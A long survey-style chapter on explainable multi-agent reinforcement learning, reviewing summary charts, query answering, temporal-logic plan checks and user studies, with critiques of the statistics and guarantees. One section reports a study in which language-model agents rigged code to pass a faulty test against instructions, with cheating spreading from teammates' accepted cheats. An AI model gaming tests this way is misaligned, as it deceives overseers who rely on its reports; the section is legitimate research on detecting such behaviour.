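The rescue robots share a goal. In games and markets, agents compete, and one may choose an action because of what a rival will do or believe. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024) say in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* that explanation methods for cooperative agents don't address competition, cheap talk (messages that don't directly affect payoffs and commit nobody) or the signals that agents send through their actions. They designed methods for these situations and tested them with people on two games, including a version of the seven-player strategy game Diplomacy in which players can't exchange messages.

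*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that the best policy against an opponent may also be random. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays each move with probability one third can't be exploited. When a user asks why it played rock instead of paper, predicates and reward differences can't explain the choice, because no predicate separates the two moves and all the reward differences are zero. The useful answer is that the agent's whole policy is to choose at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

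Counterfactual questions can have several answers too. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds arrows between the agents' strategies to the causal graph, because each agent's best strategy may depend on the other's. These arrows can form a cycle. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right, and each choice is best for one robot if the other makes it too. To say what would have happened under different conditions, a system must either assume which solution the robots would have settled on or make only claims that hold in all of them.

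### Whose preferences, and who may know them

The agents can also include people. In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) proposed a research programme for systems whose decisions affect several people with conflicting preferences. Users of such a system may not even know its goal, because it depends on what the others want.

In one example, a ride-sharing system asks Bob to share a taxi with Alice and drops her off first. It could tell Bob that the stop adds only 5 minutes to his trip, or that dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers. It could also mention that he saves $10, that Alice pays $30, or that she teaches at 8 am and would otherwise be late. The last two facts might persuade Bob that the arrangement is fair, but Alice may want to keep them private. In a second example, Bob and Alice are teachers, and Bob has to teach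 until 4 pm, later than he would like, because Alice can't work after 2 pm. Whether the system should tell him this may depend on whether they are friends.

Kraus and colleagues suggest generating several explanations and using a model of the user to choose the one most likely to increase satisfaction. They also want systems to hold a dialogue with users, and they list truthfulness and the ethics of withholding information among the open problems. Aiming for satisfaction is risky because "You save $10" may be true and please Bob most, even if his savings played no part in the decision to drop Alice first. The system should therefore check that an explanation is faithful to the actual reasons for a decision before considering how much the user will like it.

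### Cheating learned from a teammate

Recent experiments with language-model agents show behaviour that studying one agent alone would not explain. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

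Part of this increase came from the teams' instructions, which included the statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That statement alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A closer comparison varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model tested. The model's weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same, so the difference came from the teammate's work.

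Someone reading a log of the agent working alone would probably conclude that it rarely cheats. To answer "When do you cheat?" correctly, a system would need a predicate about the teammate, such as "an accepted cheat is in the record". One answer to "Why did you cheat?" is the acceptance, which the agents often cited in their written reasoning. Written reasoning can leave out the real cause, so Vaid gives more weight to experiments that changed the label. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

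Whether an agent cheats depends on its model as well as on the other agents around it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

In another experiment, the agents moved on to a second problem, where the record started empty. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. An explanation based only on the second problem would have left out the teammate's cheat, because it was no longer in the record.

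## How can a centrally controlled team answer questions?

In 2022, Boggess and colleagues developed a method for answering questions about a team controlled by one centralised policy. Their example was the rescue team of one aerial and two ground robots. The method first condenses the team's behaviour into a small model, then uses that model to summarise what the team usually does and to answer "when", "why not" and "what" questions.

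### Building a small model of the team

The method starts with a trained joint policy, which gives the probability of each joint action in each joint state. The researchers run the team and record every step as a joint state, a joint action and the next joint state. The program then evaluates the user's predicates for every robot, six per robot in the rescue team, and merges joint states in which every predicate has the same value. For example, all joint states in which the aerial robot is next to the victim and neither ground robot is near a task become one joint abstract state, wherever the ground robots are on the grid.

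Next, the program counts how often each joint action led from one abstract state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a multi-agent Markov decision process, which consists of the joint abstract states, the joint actions and the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′). In the rescue team's model, 577 transitions connect the 63 abstract states. Boggess adapted this step from Topin and Veloso's graphs for single agents, though here the user's predicates determine how states are grouped.

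The probabilities the program calculates depend on what it divides the counts by. Suppose the team visits one abstract state 100 times. On 95 visits it makes the same joint move, which leads to state A 60 times and state B 35 times. On the other 5 it makes a rare move that always leads to state C. Dividing by the number of visits gives 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the probabilities that the team will go to A, B and C. Dividing by the number of times the team made each move gives 0.63, 0.37 and 1, which are only the probabilities of each result once the team has made that move.

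*Intention-aware policy graphs* divides by the number of visits. Boggess and colleagues say only that they count frequencies. But *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023), which extends their method to questions about the order of tasks, defines the transition function separately for each move. If the program works that way, it could treat state C as the most likely next step, although the team goes there one time in twenty.

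The researchers call the model sound because every transition in it occurred at least once in the recorded runs. But Boggess and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a model built from samples may miss some of the team's behaviour. There may also have been too few samples to estimate the probabilities reliably. The 2022 experiments trained and evaluated each team for at most 10,000 steps. If each step was a single move, the 5,048 transitions in the model of a team with four rescue robots were observed only about twice each on average.

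"Centrally controlled" is also only a loose description of the teams that Boggess and colleagues trained. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (2020) credits the multi-agent Markov decision process to Boutilier (1996) and describes it as a model in which agents observe the global state when they choose actions. However, Boggess and colleagues used an algorithm from *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) that was designed for training decentralised policies. The joint policy in the experiments therefore combines several separate policies, and only the recording is central.

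If each robot sees only the neighbouring squares, two robots on opposite sides of the victim can't see each other. The answer "The aerial robot rescues the victim when a ground robot is there too" may then correctly describe when rescues happen, but the aerial robot can't be responding to the ground robot's presence.

### The most probable run

A model with hundreds of transitions is still too complicated for a person to take in, so Boggess and colleagues summarize the policy by showing only the most probable path from the start to a state where the team has finished all its tasks.

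The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities. Shortest-route algorithms add lengths, so the program gives each transition the length −log T(s, a, s′). Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers, and the minus sign turns the largest product into the smallest sum. For example, a path with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has a product of 0.45 and a length of 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. A path with probabilities 0.7 and 0.7 has a product of 0.49 and a length of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, so it is more probable and shorter. Because no probability exceeds 1, no length is negative, so Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, can find the most probable path.

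The rescue team's most probable path passes through eight abstract states. The program keeps only the steps at which a robot completes a task and arranges them in a chart:

| Robot | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial robot | victim | | fire |
| First ground robot | | obstacle | |
| Second ground robot | victim | obstacle | |

Two robots with the same task in the same column of the chart worked on it together. The chart also shows whether the obstacle or the fire came first, which nobody could tell from the robots' separate logs.

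The most probable path may still be rare. With five rescue robots, the path has 24 states, and if each of its 23 transitions had a probability of 90%, the team would follow the whole path in only about 9% of its missions. The path can also show the tasks in a less common order. Suppose the team rescues the victim first in 70% of its missions, by seven paths with a probability of 10% each. In the other 30%, it removes the obstacle first, by one path with a probability of 20% and another with 10%. The most probable path is the one with 20%, so the chart would put the obstacle first. Adding up the probabilities of all paths with the same order would avoid this.

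A path can even combine parts of different missions. In the 2022 method, a completion predicate is true only at the step when the robot finishes the task, so a moment when no robot is near a task looks the same before and after the rescue. A path through that state can join the beginning of one mission to the end of another, giving a sequence that may never have occurred as a whole, although each transition in it did. The 2023 version removes this ambiguity because its predicates record which tasks each robot has completed so far.

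### Finding the missing helper

To answer "When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?", the direct adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method checks all 63 abstract states. A state is a target if the team ever took a joint action there that included the aerial robot rescuing the victim. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm then looks for a formula that separates the targets from all other states.

The single-agent method counted a state as a target only if the action was the most frequent one there, but here one rescue in a hundred visits is enough. "The aerial robot rescues the victim when ..." therefore means that the robot has done so at least once under these conditions, though a user will probably think it usually does.

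The formula from this direct approach includes conditions about the fire and the obstacle but omits the helper. Boggess and colleagues correct this with a relevance filter. The designer enters the cooperation requirements of each task, and the program uses them to select the agents, predicates and actions relevant to the question. A rescue requires the aerial robot and either ground robot, so all three robots are relevant, but the only relevant predicates are the two about the victim. The program also replaces the aerial robot's rescue action with two permitted pairs of actions, each a joint rescue by the aerial robot and one ground robot. A state is now a target only if the team performed one of these pairs there.

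Three robots with two predicates each leave 6 variables instead of 18. The number of possible "and" conditions falls from about 387 million to 729. The answers change as follows:

| Question | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| When does the aerial robot rescue the victim? | When it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the obstacle. | When it and the first ground robot both detect the victim, or when it and the second ground robot both do. |
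| Why don't the ground robots remove the obstacle in this state? | Because the first one does not detect it. | Because neither of them detects it. |
| What does the aerial robot do when it detects the victim? | It can rescue the victim, move or wait. | It is most likely to rescue the victim. |

For the "why not" question, the program reverses the comparison. The present state is the only target, and the non-targets are the states in which the two ground robots remove the obstacle. The formula describes how the present state differs from them. The unfiltered answer is true but would mislead a technician, who might move the first ground robot next to the obstacle and find that nothing happens. The filtered answer is better because it names both robots, although "neither of them detects it" leaves unclear whether detection by one robot would be enough.

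For the "what" question, the program looks up the recorded actions, as it would for a single agent. With the filter, it first discards actions that are not relevant to the predicate and then picks the most frequent remaining action, so the action it calls "most likely" may not be the most frequent overall. Suppose the aerial robot detects the victim on 100 occasions, waits for a helper on 80 of them and rescues the victim on the other 20. If rescuing is the only relevant action, the program discards the 80 waits and answers that the robot is most likely to rescue the victim. The unfiltered list of three actions is less helpful but accurate.

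### What the designer puts in

The filtered "when" answer partly repeats what the designer entered. The designer tells the program that a rescue takes the aerial robot and a ground robot, and the user learns that the aerial robot rescues the victim when a ground robot is there too. This can still help a user who doesn't know the rules of the task. The answer also depends on the recorded runs. If the team had learned never to use the second ground robot for rescues, only the first would appear in the answer.

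But the filter can hide behaviour the designer didn't expect. Suppose the aerial robot often tries to rescue the victim alone, which achieves nothing. These attempts contain neither of the permitted pairs, so they can't make a state a target, and the answer leaves out the fault a technician would be looking for. Or suppose the team has learned to abandon the victim whenever a robot detects the fire. The filter removes the predicates about the fire, so no answer about the rescue can include them.

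Boggess and colleagues call the fire and the obstacle in the unfiltered answer redundant. Neither matters to the rules for a rescue, but the policy might still respond to them. An engineer could check by running the policy in the same situation with and without a fire nearby.

The program might not need the list of cooperation requirements. The summary chart identifies partners from the recorded runs by finding agents that complete the same task at the same step, and a filter could take its pairs of actions from there. The filter would then leave out agents that could help but haven't done so yet. However, Boggess and colleagues still use domain knowledge to choose the relevant predicates in their 2025 method for agents that act separately.

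### How large a team can be

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of team. Besides the rescue robots, there were warehouse robots that deliver requested items and foragers that collect food scattered on a grid, sometimes by working together. The table gives the time an ordinary laptop took to answer a "when" question, with a limit of one hour:

| Team | Abstract states | Without the filter | With the filter |
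|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rescue robots | 63 | 0.07 s | 0.001 s |
| 4 rescue robots | 732 | over an hour | 0.03 s |
| 5 rescue robots | 839 | over an hour | 0.07 s |
| 4 warehouse robots | 16 | 3.3 s | 0.08 s |
| 19 warehouse robots | 114 | over an hour | 3.9 s |
| 4 foragers | 15 | 3.6 s | 0.001 s |
| 9 foragers | 482 | over an hour | 0.2 s |

Without the filter, adding one more rescue robot increased the program's running time from a fraction of a second to more than an hour. "Why not" questions reached the limit for the same teams, while "what" questions never took more than 25 milliseconds because they don't need the Quine-McCluskey algorithm. The program produced every summary within a second.

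The warehouse simulator allowed at most 19 robots. The model of a team that size has only 114 abstract states, far fewer than the 839 for five rescue robots. A model's size depends on how finely the predicates distinguish states as well as on the number of robots, so a small model of a large team may just be coarse.

The filter also does little to stop answers from growing when many robots could help. With three, four and five rescue robots, the filtered "when" answer contained 4, 6 and 10 conditions. A formula made of "and", "or" and "not" can't express "at least one ground robot" briefly, so it must list each possible pair.

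### What 116 people could work out

In a user study, 116 people recruited through university mailing lists answered multiple-choice questions about rescue teams and earned a bonus for correct answers. Everyone tried both versions of each kind of explanation, with different questions of similar difficulty.

The researchers compared the summary chart with an animation of the same path. Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. They rated the chart significantly higher only for completeness, and the researchers suggest that people liked watching the robots move.

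In a sample question from the study, participants had to say which robots are required to remove an obstacle. The chart makes this easy to answer, but one path shows only which robots did the work that time. Someone who read the rescue team's chart above in the same way would wrongly conclude that the victim can't be rescued without the second ground robot.

For the answers in words, each participant got six questions with the filter and six without, two for each type of question. In a typical question, participants saw a map and an explanation of when a robot rescues a victim, and had to say whether the robot does so on that map. They averaged 5.2 correct answers out of 6 with the filter and 2.3 without.

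That is a large difference, but 2.3 is about what guessing would produce. The published samples of "when" and "why not" questions have two possible answers, and the "what" sample has five actions besides "I don't know". If all the questions followed this pattern, guessing every time would get 2.4 right on average. The unfiltered answers therefore seem not to have helped with these questions, which makes them an easy baseline to beat. The study also had no group that read only the designer's rule, "A rescue takes the aerial robot and one ground robot". That rule might have worked just as well for some of the questions.

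Participants rated the filtered answers significantly higher on all seven scales, including understanding, satisfaction and trust. Higher trust is good only if the answers describe the team accurately, which participants could not check.

The study's statistics probably contain an error. Boggess and colleagues report a paired t-test, which compares each person's two scores, with 1,390 degrees of freedom, but a paired test on 116 people has 115. The number 1,390 fits a different calculation, which treats the 116 × 12 = 1,392 answers as independent observations in two groups (1,392 − 2 = 1,390). The reported t-value of 21.1 (ignoring its sign) also roughly matches this calculation, which gives about 21.5 from the published averages. The comparison of charts and animations has the same problem, with 462 degrees of freedom from 116 × 4 = 464 answers.

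Twelve answers from one person are not independent, because someone who misreads the maps will probably get several of them wrong. Counting them separately can make a result look more certain than it is. The scores had standard deviations of 1.7 with the filter and 1.0 without it, so the standard deviation of the differences can't be more than 2.7. Even at 2.7, a correct paired test would give a t-value of about 11.6, far above what significance requires, so the conclusion still holds. In the later studies, the researchers report 87 degrees of freedom for 88 participants and 19 for 20, which is correct for a paired test.

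## How can agents answer questions about an alternative plan?

A technician who has seen a rescue team's summary chart may ask why the robots don't clear the obstacle first, or why one of them doesn't fetch the victim while the others deal with the fire. The alternative plan, or foil, is then a sequence of tasks spread over several robots. Methods for single agents answer such questions by showing what the user's plan would lead to, by naming a condition that the plan violates, or by finding a change to the environment that would make the agent adopt the plan. All of these methods require a lot of computation when applied to teams.

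### What the user's plan would lead to

The method of van der Waa and colleagues adds a bonus to the moves the user proposed and simulates the resulting foil policy alongside the agent's own. At each simulated state, the bonus is meant to make up for the reward that the proposed move loses compared with the learned one, plus a small margin. The method multiplies the bonus by e^−(d/σ)², where d is the distance from the present state and σ controls how quickly the bonus shrinks with distance. With σ at two squares, 37% of the bonus remains at two squares away and under 2% at four. The published formula subtracts the two rewards in the wrong order. For the delivery robot, which earns −9 for going east and −1 for going north, this error would turn the bonus for going east into a penalty of more than 8.

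A team's foil policy has to choose among joint actions, which would increase from 125 to 15,625 if the rescue team doubled to six robots. The user would have to say what every robot should do, and the program would have to simulate both policies over joint states. Van der Waa and colleagues had not yet tried the method on complex tasks, and even for one agent, they were concerned about the computation needed to simulate several policies in large state spaces.

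### The condition that is missing

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that looks for why a user's plan would fail. In an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent plans to jump over a skull to reach a key, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. In the simulator, walking into the skull fails. The program lists all the predicates that are false at that moment, such as "there is no skull on the left" or "the agent is on a ladder". It then takes random walks from states along the two plans and collects states in which walking left works. If a predicate is false in one of those states, it can't be a requirement, so the program crosses it off. It reports one of the remaining predicates as the missing precondition. If none remain, it reports that the list of predicates is too short to explain the failure.

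If the user's plan would work but cost more than the agent's, the program names the expensive steps. For example, attacking the skull costs at least 500 points, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. The researchers added the attack action for illustration.

The classifiers that detect the predicates make mistakes, so the program also calculates how probable each explanation is. In one of the four tests on Montezuma's Revenge, the correct precondition reached a probability of only 51%. That precondition was true in so many states that finding it true whenever the action worked was weak evidence that the action required it.

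These explanations helped people in a box-pushing puzzle where they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. The 23 students who were told the missing precondition after a failed move finished in an average of 44 seconds. The 25 who saw a saliency map instead took 134 seconds, although the highlighted area always included the switch.

Applying the method to a team would take many more random walks. Even with two robots next to the victim, if each picks one of five actions at random, they will try the rescue together only once in 25 attempts. The missing condition may also be something another robot has to do at the same moment, which a list of predicates about the state can't express. The method also explains only the first action that fails, so if a plan for three robots has several faults, the user would have to correct one and ask again to learn about the next.

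### A world in which the user would be right

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a taxi that drives to a fuel station before it collects its passenger. An observer who doesn't know that the taxi needs fuel expects it to go straight to the passenger. To explain the difference, a program changes the environment and retrains the taxi to see whether it now does what the observer expected. The taxi still goes to the fuel station first if it can drive through walls, but it goes straight to the passenger if it can drive without fuel, so the explanation is that it needs fuel. If several sets of changes would work, the program looks for the smallest.

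This comes closer to explaining why the agent prefers its own plan than a missing precondition does, because it shows what makes that plan worth learning. But the evidence comes from newly trained agents. The original taxi might have visited the fuel station only out of a habit it picked up by chance in training. Retraining could then remove the habit regardless of what the program had changed, and the explanation would be wrong about the cause.

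The search is also slow. The experiments allowed at most three changes at a time. With 20 possible changes, that limit gives 1,350 combinations, and the basic method trains an agent from scratch for each one it tries. Finkelstein and colleagues trained their agents for 600,000 to 1,000,000 episodes per environment. They sped up the search by starting from the policy already learned and by testing groups of changes together. In one domain, the basic search took more than seven times as long.

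The experiments also included two small team tasks, one with two agents pushing boxes and one with several taxis. The faster search again took the least time, but it reproduced up to 10% less of the behaviour the observer expected. The method can therefore work for small teams, but each explanation may require training the whole team many times.

### Tasks, robots and an order

In 2023, Boggess and colleagues developed a method for teams that needs no retraining. The user lists some tasks, the robots that should do each one, and the order, but doesn't have to specify individual moves. The team may do unlisted tasks at any time.

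Their example is a rescue team of robots I, II and III. Its summary chart shows this plan:

| Robot | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot I | | obstacle | victim |
| Robot II | fire | obstacle | |
| Robot III | fire | | victim |

The user asks why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle first, after which robot I would rescue the victim alone and robots II and III would fight the fire. The program translates the question into a formula of probabilistic temporal logic, a language for statements about what may happen over time and how likely it is:

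P>0 [◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ ◇τ₃))]

Each τ stands for a task completed by exactly the robots the user named, ∧ means "and", and ◇ means "eventually". The formula means "There is some chance that robots I and II eventually remove the obstacle, robot I eventually rescues the victim after that, and robots II and III eventually fight the fire after that."

In this logic, "eventually" includes the present moment. If two separate groups of robots completed two tasks in the same step, the formula would count the tasks as being in the requested order. This could happen in other teams, but not in this team's own plan, where any two tasks share a robot and each robot can complete only one task per step.

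### Searching the model and sampling more

The program then builds an abstraction of the joint policy from recorded runs, as in the 2022 method. Here the predicates record which tasks each robot has completed. A model checker, which systematically examines the possible paths through a model, searches the abstraction for a path that satisfies the formula. If it finds one, the program answers "yes", meaning the team can carry out the user's plan under its present policy.

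If there is no such path, the recorded runs may have missed it, so the program collects more runs. It scores each state along a path by how many of the requested tasks the team has completed in the requested order. Once the team breaks that order, the score becomes minus infinity and the program stops following that path. For the question "Why don't robots II and III fight the fire, after which robot II removes the obstacle alone?", the starting state scores 0 and the state after they fight the fire scores 1. The state after robots I and II remove the obstacle together scores minus infinity.

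The program starts new runs of the team from the states with the highest scores, where the team has already done part of what the user wants. If scores tie, it begins with the states that have the fewest recorded samples. Boggess and colleagues allowed ten new runs of at most 50 steps each. The program adds the new steps to the model and checks the formula again. If there is still no path, it explains why.

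### Two failures and their repairs

In the model of the example team, three digits for each robot show whether it has helped with the fire, the obstacle and the victim, in that order:

| Moment | Robot I | Robot II | Robot III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| After the fire | 000 | 100 | 100 |
| After the obstacle | 010 | 110 | 100 |
| After the rescue | 011 | 110 | 101 |

The user wanted the obstacle removed first. No path does this, so the highest score is 0 and the first task on the list has failed. The program collects the states in which any robots have just removed the obstacle and uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to separate them from all other states, which gives the formula "robots II and III have fought the fire and robots I and II have removed the obstacle." Because a robot can complete only one task per step, robots II and III must have fought the fire earlier.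 The first explanation is that the robots must fight the fire before they can remove the obstacle.

The program then repairs the question by moving the fire task to the front and checks it again. The first two tasks now succeed, but the rescue by robot I alone fails. In the recorded rescue, robots I and III both helped the victim, so the second explanation is that robot I needs robot III's help. The program adds robot III to the rescue, and the model checker finds a path. Every failure now has an explanation, so the program stops.

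If the team never completed a task in any recorded run, the program has no states to compare, so it reports that it has not observed the task and removes the task from the question.

The repairs are meant to change the user's plan as little as possible, but in this example they turn it back into the plan the team already had. The user learns of two problems with the proposal, but not whether any other order is available.

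The two formulas are also hard to reproduce from the published procedure, which counts every state that did not occur as a non-target. If the only target is the state after the obstacle in the table, nothing can merge with it, so the formula should contain all nine predicates, five of them negated. But the published formula contains only the four that are true. For the rescue, six predicates are true in the state shown, but the published formula contains only the two about the victim. Boggess and colleagues describe no step that removes the other four. With them, the second explanation would also have listed the fire and the obstacle among the things that must come before the rescue.

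### "Cannot" or "never does"?

The program bases the explanation "The robots cannot remove the obstacle" only on what the team did under its present policy, though it sounds like a fact about the building. Suppose either task could come first, but the team learned to start with the fire every time. The recorded runs would look the same as if the fire had to come first, and the program would give the same explanation. A user might then reject a task order that would work and might even be faster.

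A safer answer would be that the team always fought the fire before it removed the obstacle in the recorded runs. To test whether this order is necessary, an engineer could make the robots try to remove the obstacle first in a simulator, much as COViz does with a single action. If the attempt succeeds, comparing the rewards of the two orders would show whether the team has a good reason to fight the fire first.

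A definite reason is easier to give when a planning program controls the robots, because the program already has a list of rules, which a learned policy lacks. *CE-MRS* (2024) describes a method for such teams. The user proposes a different division of tasks, and the system works out a schedule and routes for it. If the proposal can't work, the system gives information about the cause, such as the robots' abilities, the tasks' requirements or scheduling constraints.

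### What a "yes" is worth

Boggess and colleagues state a two-part guarantee for their method, though both parts are weaker than they sound. The first is that if the answer is "yes", the team can follow the plan. The second is that otherwise the explanations are correct, meaning they identify causes of failure, and complete, meaning they cover every failure.

Boggess and colleagues prove that a "yes" is correct by arguing that every transition in the model occurred at least once, so the team can follow any path through the model. But the transitions may come from different runs. Suppose the rescue team has a fourth task, rescuing a second victim. In some runs, it fights the fire, removes the obstacle and rescues both victims. In others, it removes the obstacle first, then fights the fire and rescues the first victim, but always gets stuck before it reaches the second. If the same robots do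 each task in both kinds of run, the runs pass through the same abstract state after the first rescue, because the predicates record who completed which task but not the order.

The model then contains a path from the obstacle to the second rescue. A user who asks about this plan gets a "yes", although the team never carries it out. Recording completed tasks prevents some mistaken combinations of different missions, but not this one. The program could avoid the error by running the policy until it produces a complete run that fits the question, and showing the user that run.

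*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) answers questions about a single agent with clips of its recorded runs. Users choose from drop-down menus how a clip should start and end, and what should happen in between. The menus for a driving simulation allow 30,000 different questions. The system turns the user's choices into a temporal-logic formula and searches a library of recordings for matching clips. People without expertise in AI could understand and write the questions, and participants with some knowledge of AI found faults more successfully with *ASQ-IT* than with a fixed summary. The clips show what the agent actually did, but users have to work out why.

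A correct "yes" may still not answer the user's question, which was why the team doesn't follow the plan. The formula requires only a probability greater than zero, so the answer is "yes" even if the team follows the plan once in a thousand missions, and the user doesn't learn why the team usually does something else. A higher threshold such as P≥0.9 would show whether the team follows the plan reliably, but the model would then need accurate probabilities. With a threshold of zero, it only matters which transitions occurred.

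*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) uses such thresholds to describe how policies differ. Its program receives models of desirable and undesirable policies and searches for a short formula that is true only of the desirable ones. In a simulated office, one possible formula is true if the robot has at least a 90% chance of collecting coffee and then reaching the office, and at least a 90% chance of never touching a decoration. A user could learn from such a formula how an alternative policy differs from the agent's own, but someone would have to train the alternative first. The number of possible formulas also grows exponentially with their length.

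### What a "no" is worth

A "no" means that the program found no suitable path in its samples. Boggess and colleagues say that if enough extra runs find no such path, the plan is infeasible with high probability, but they don't calculate that probability for the ten runs they used. If the team follows the user's plan in 5% of its missions, ten independent runs from the start will all miss it about 60% of the time. The program would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a plan that the team follows in 1% of its missions. The original recordings help, and so does starting runs from promising states. But in the obstacle example, every recorded path begins with the fire, so the program can sample only from the starting state.

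The limit of 50 steps also matters. If the robots need 60 steps from the chosen state to complete the next task, they won't complete it in any extra run. A useful "no" answer would therefore include the number and length of the runs it is based on.

The proof that the explanations are complete has a similar weakness. It shows that the program repairs or removes each failure and eventually stops, then concludes that the explanations are correct and complete by definition. So the program has dealt with every failure in its model, but the model may be missing paths, and a condition that was true in every recorded success may not be a real requirement.

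*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) judges the line of work that began with the 2022 method more favourably. It concludes that the explanations are reliable because they come directly from the part of the system that generates the behaviour, but they actually come from a sampled and simplified model of that behaviour. The paper does point out that the answers describe likely paths instead of one particular run, so a user who asks about yesterday's mission gets an answer about missions in general.

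A program can rule out a plan more reliably if it examines every state the team can reach. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) describes a way to do this for agents that take turns. The program uses a complete model of the environment to find each reachable state, gets the action chosen there by the agent whose turn it is, and then checks the result. The agents must see the full state and choose their actions from that alone. If an agent chooses at random, the program keeps only its most probable action, so it can still miss a plan that depends on a less probable one.

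Another approach is to calculate a set guaranteed to include every situation an agent could encounter. If the plan is not in the set, the answer "no" is reliable, but a "yes" may depend on a situation that could never arise. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes this problem for agents with memory, whose internal state depends on everything they have seen so far. It lists verifying these agents and verifying teams of agents among the main open problems.

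### How long an answer takes

Boggess and colleagues tested 12 teams on four kinds of task. Besides rescue, foraging and warehouse work, they used a grid where some agents have to stand on pressure plates to hold doors open for the rest. Each team got one question about a feasible plan and one about an infeasible plan. These are the times for some of the teams:

| Team | Tasks | Abstract states | Feasible plan | Infeasible plan |
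|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rescue robots | 3 | 28 | 0.8 s | 2.2 s |
| 5 rescue robots | 5 | 445 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
| 5 foragers | 5 | 152 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| 2 warehouse robots | 4 | 98 | 0.8 s | 15.5 s |
| 4 warehouse robots | 8 | 1,089 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
| 9 pressure-plate agents | 5 | 132 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

Across all 12 teams, the program took 0.8 to 24.4 seconds to handle feasible plans. Infeasible plans took longer, up to about two minutes, because the program had to run the team again and explain the failures. That is fast enough for an engineer investigating a fault, but slow for a conversation.

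As in the 2022 tests, a large team can have a small model. The model of the nine pressure-plate agents has only 132 abstract states. If the agents behaved less predictably, they would reach more abstract states, and answering the same question could take much longer.

The infeasible questions for larger teams also contained more failures (three for the largest team and one for the smallest), so the results don't show how much of the extra time comes from team size and how much from the additional failures.

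### What 88 people could work out

In a user study, 88 people recruited through university mailing lists saw a team's plan (Plan A), an alternative that the team couldn't complete (Plan B), and an explanation of why Plan B failed. They then decided whether the team could complete a new plan, Plan C. Each person answered four such questions with explanations from the new method and four with explanations from Sreedharan and colleagues' method, which the researchers had adapted to teams.

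Participants answered an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with the adapted ones. The difference is highly significant, but the questions made it hard for the adapted method to do well, because it explained only the first failure in a plan and half of the questions were about plans with several failures.

In the sample question, Plan B started with the obstacle and had robot I rescue the victim alone. Plan C correctly started with the fire, but robot I still rescued the victim alone. Participants who got both explanations could see that Plan C would fail too. Those who got only the first had learned that the fire must come before the obstacle, and Plan C met that condition, so "yes" looked like the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that participants couldn't answer correctly without the second explanation.

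This probably helps explain why people did worse with the adapted explanations than if they had guessed. Choosing "yes" or "no" at random would give 2 correct answers out of 4 on average, and choosing at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure" would give 1.3. For these questions, an incomplete explanation was worse than no help. The study is good evidence that explanations should cover every failure. But like the 2022 study, it had no comparison group that read only the task's rules.

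Participants also rated the explanations on seven scales. Boggess and colleagues report significantly higher ratings for the new explanations on four of them: understanding, satisfaction, detail and actionability (whether the explanations helped people know how to answer the questions). The published statistics clearly support only the differences in satisfaction (Z = −2.2) and actionability (Z = −2.0). For understanding and detail, the paper reports p ≤ 0.05 for one and p ≤ 0.01 for the other, but both have Z = −1.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, or about half that in a one-sided test.

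Ratings of reliability and trust did not differ significantly. Neither did ratings of completeness, although one set of explanations left out failures that participants needed to know about. The researchers suggest that people misjudged completeness because they didn't know how many failures a plan contained.

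## How can agents that act separately be explained together?

To explain a centrally controlled team, a program needs a record of what every agent did at each step. Agents that run separately may each leave only a list of the tasks they completed. The rescue robots' lists didn't show whether the team removed the obstacle before or after it fought the fire. In November 2025, Boggess and colleagues published a method that works from such lists. It draws a diagram of what the lists establish about the order of tasks, then uses many such diagrams to answer "when", "why not" and "what" questions.

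### Order without a shared clock

This is an old problem in computer science. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) considers programs that run on separate computers and exchange messages. One event happened before another if both belong to the same program and the first came earlier, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects two events, Lamport calls them concurrent. They need not have happened at the same time, but nothing in the system fixes their order. The result is a partial order, which ranks only some pairs of events.

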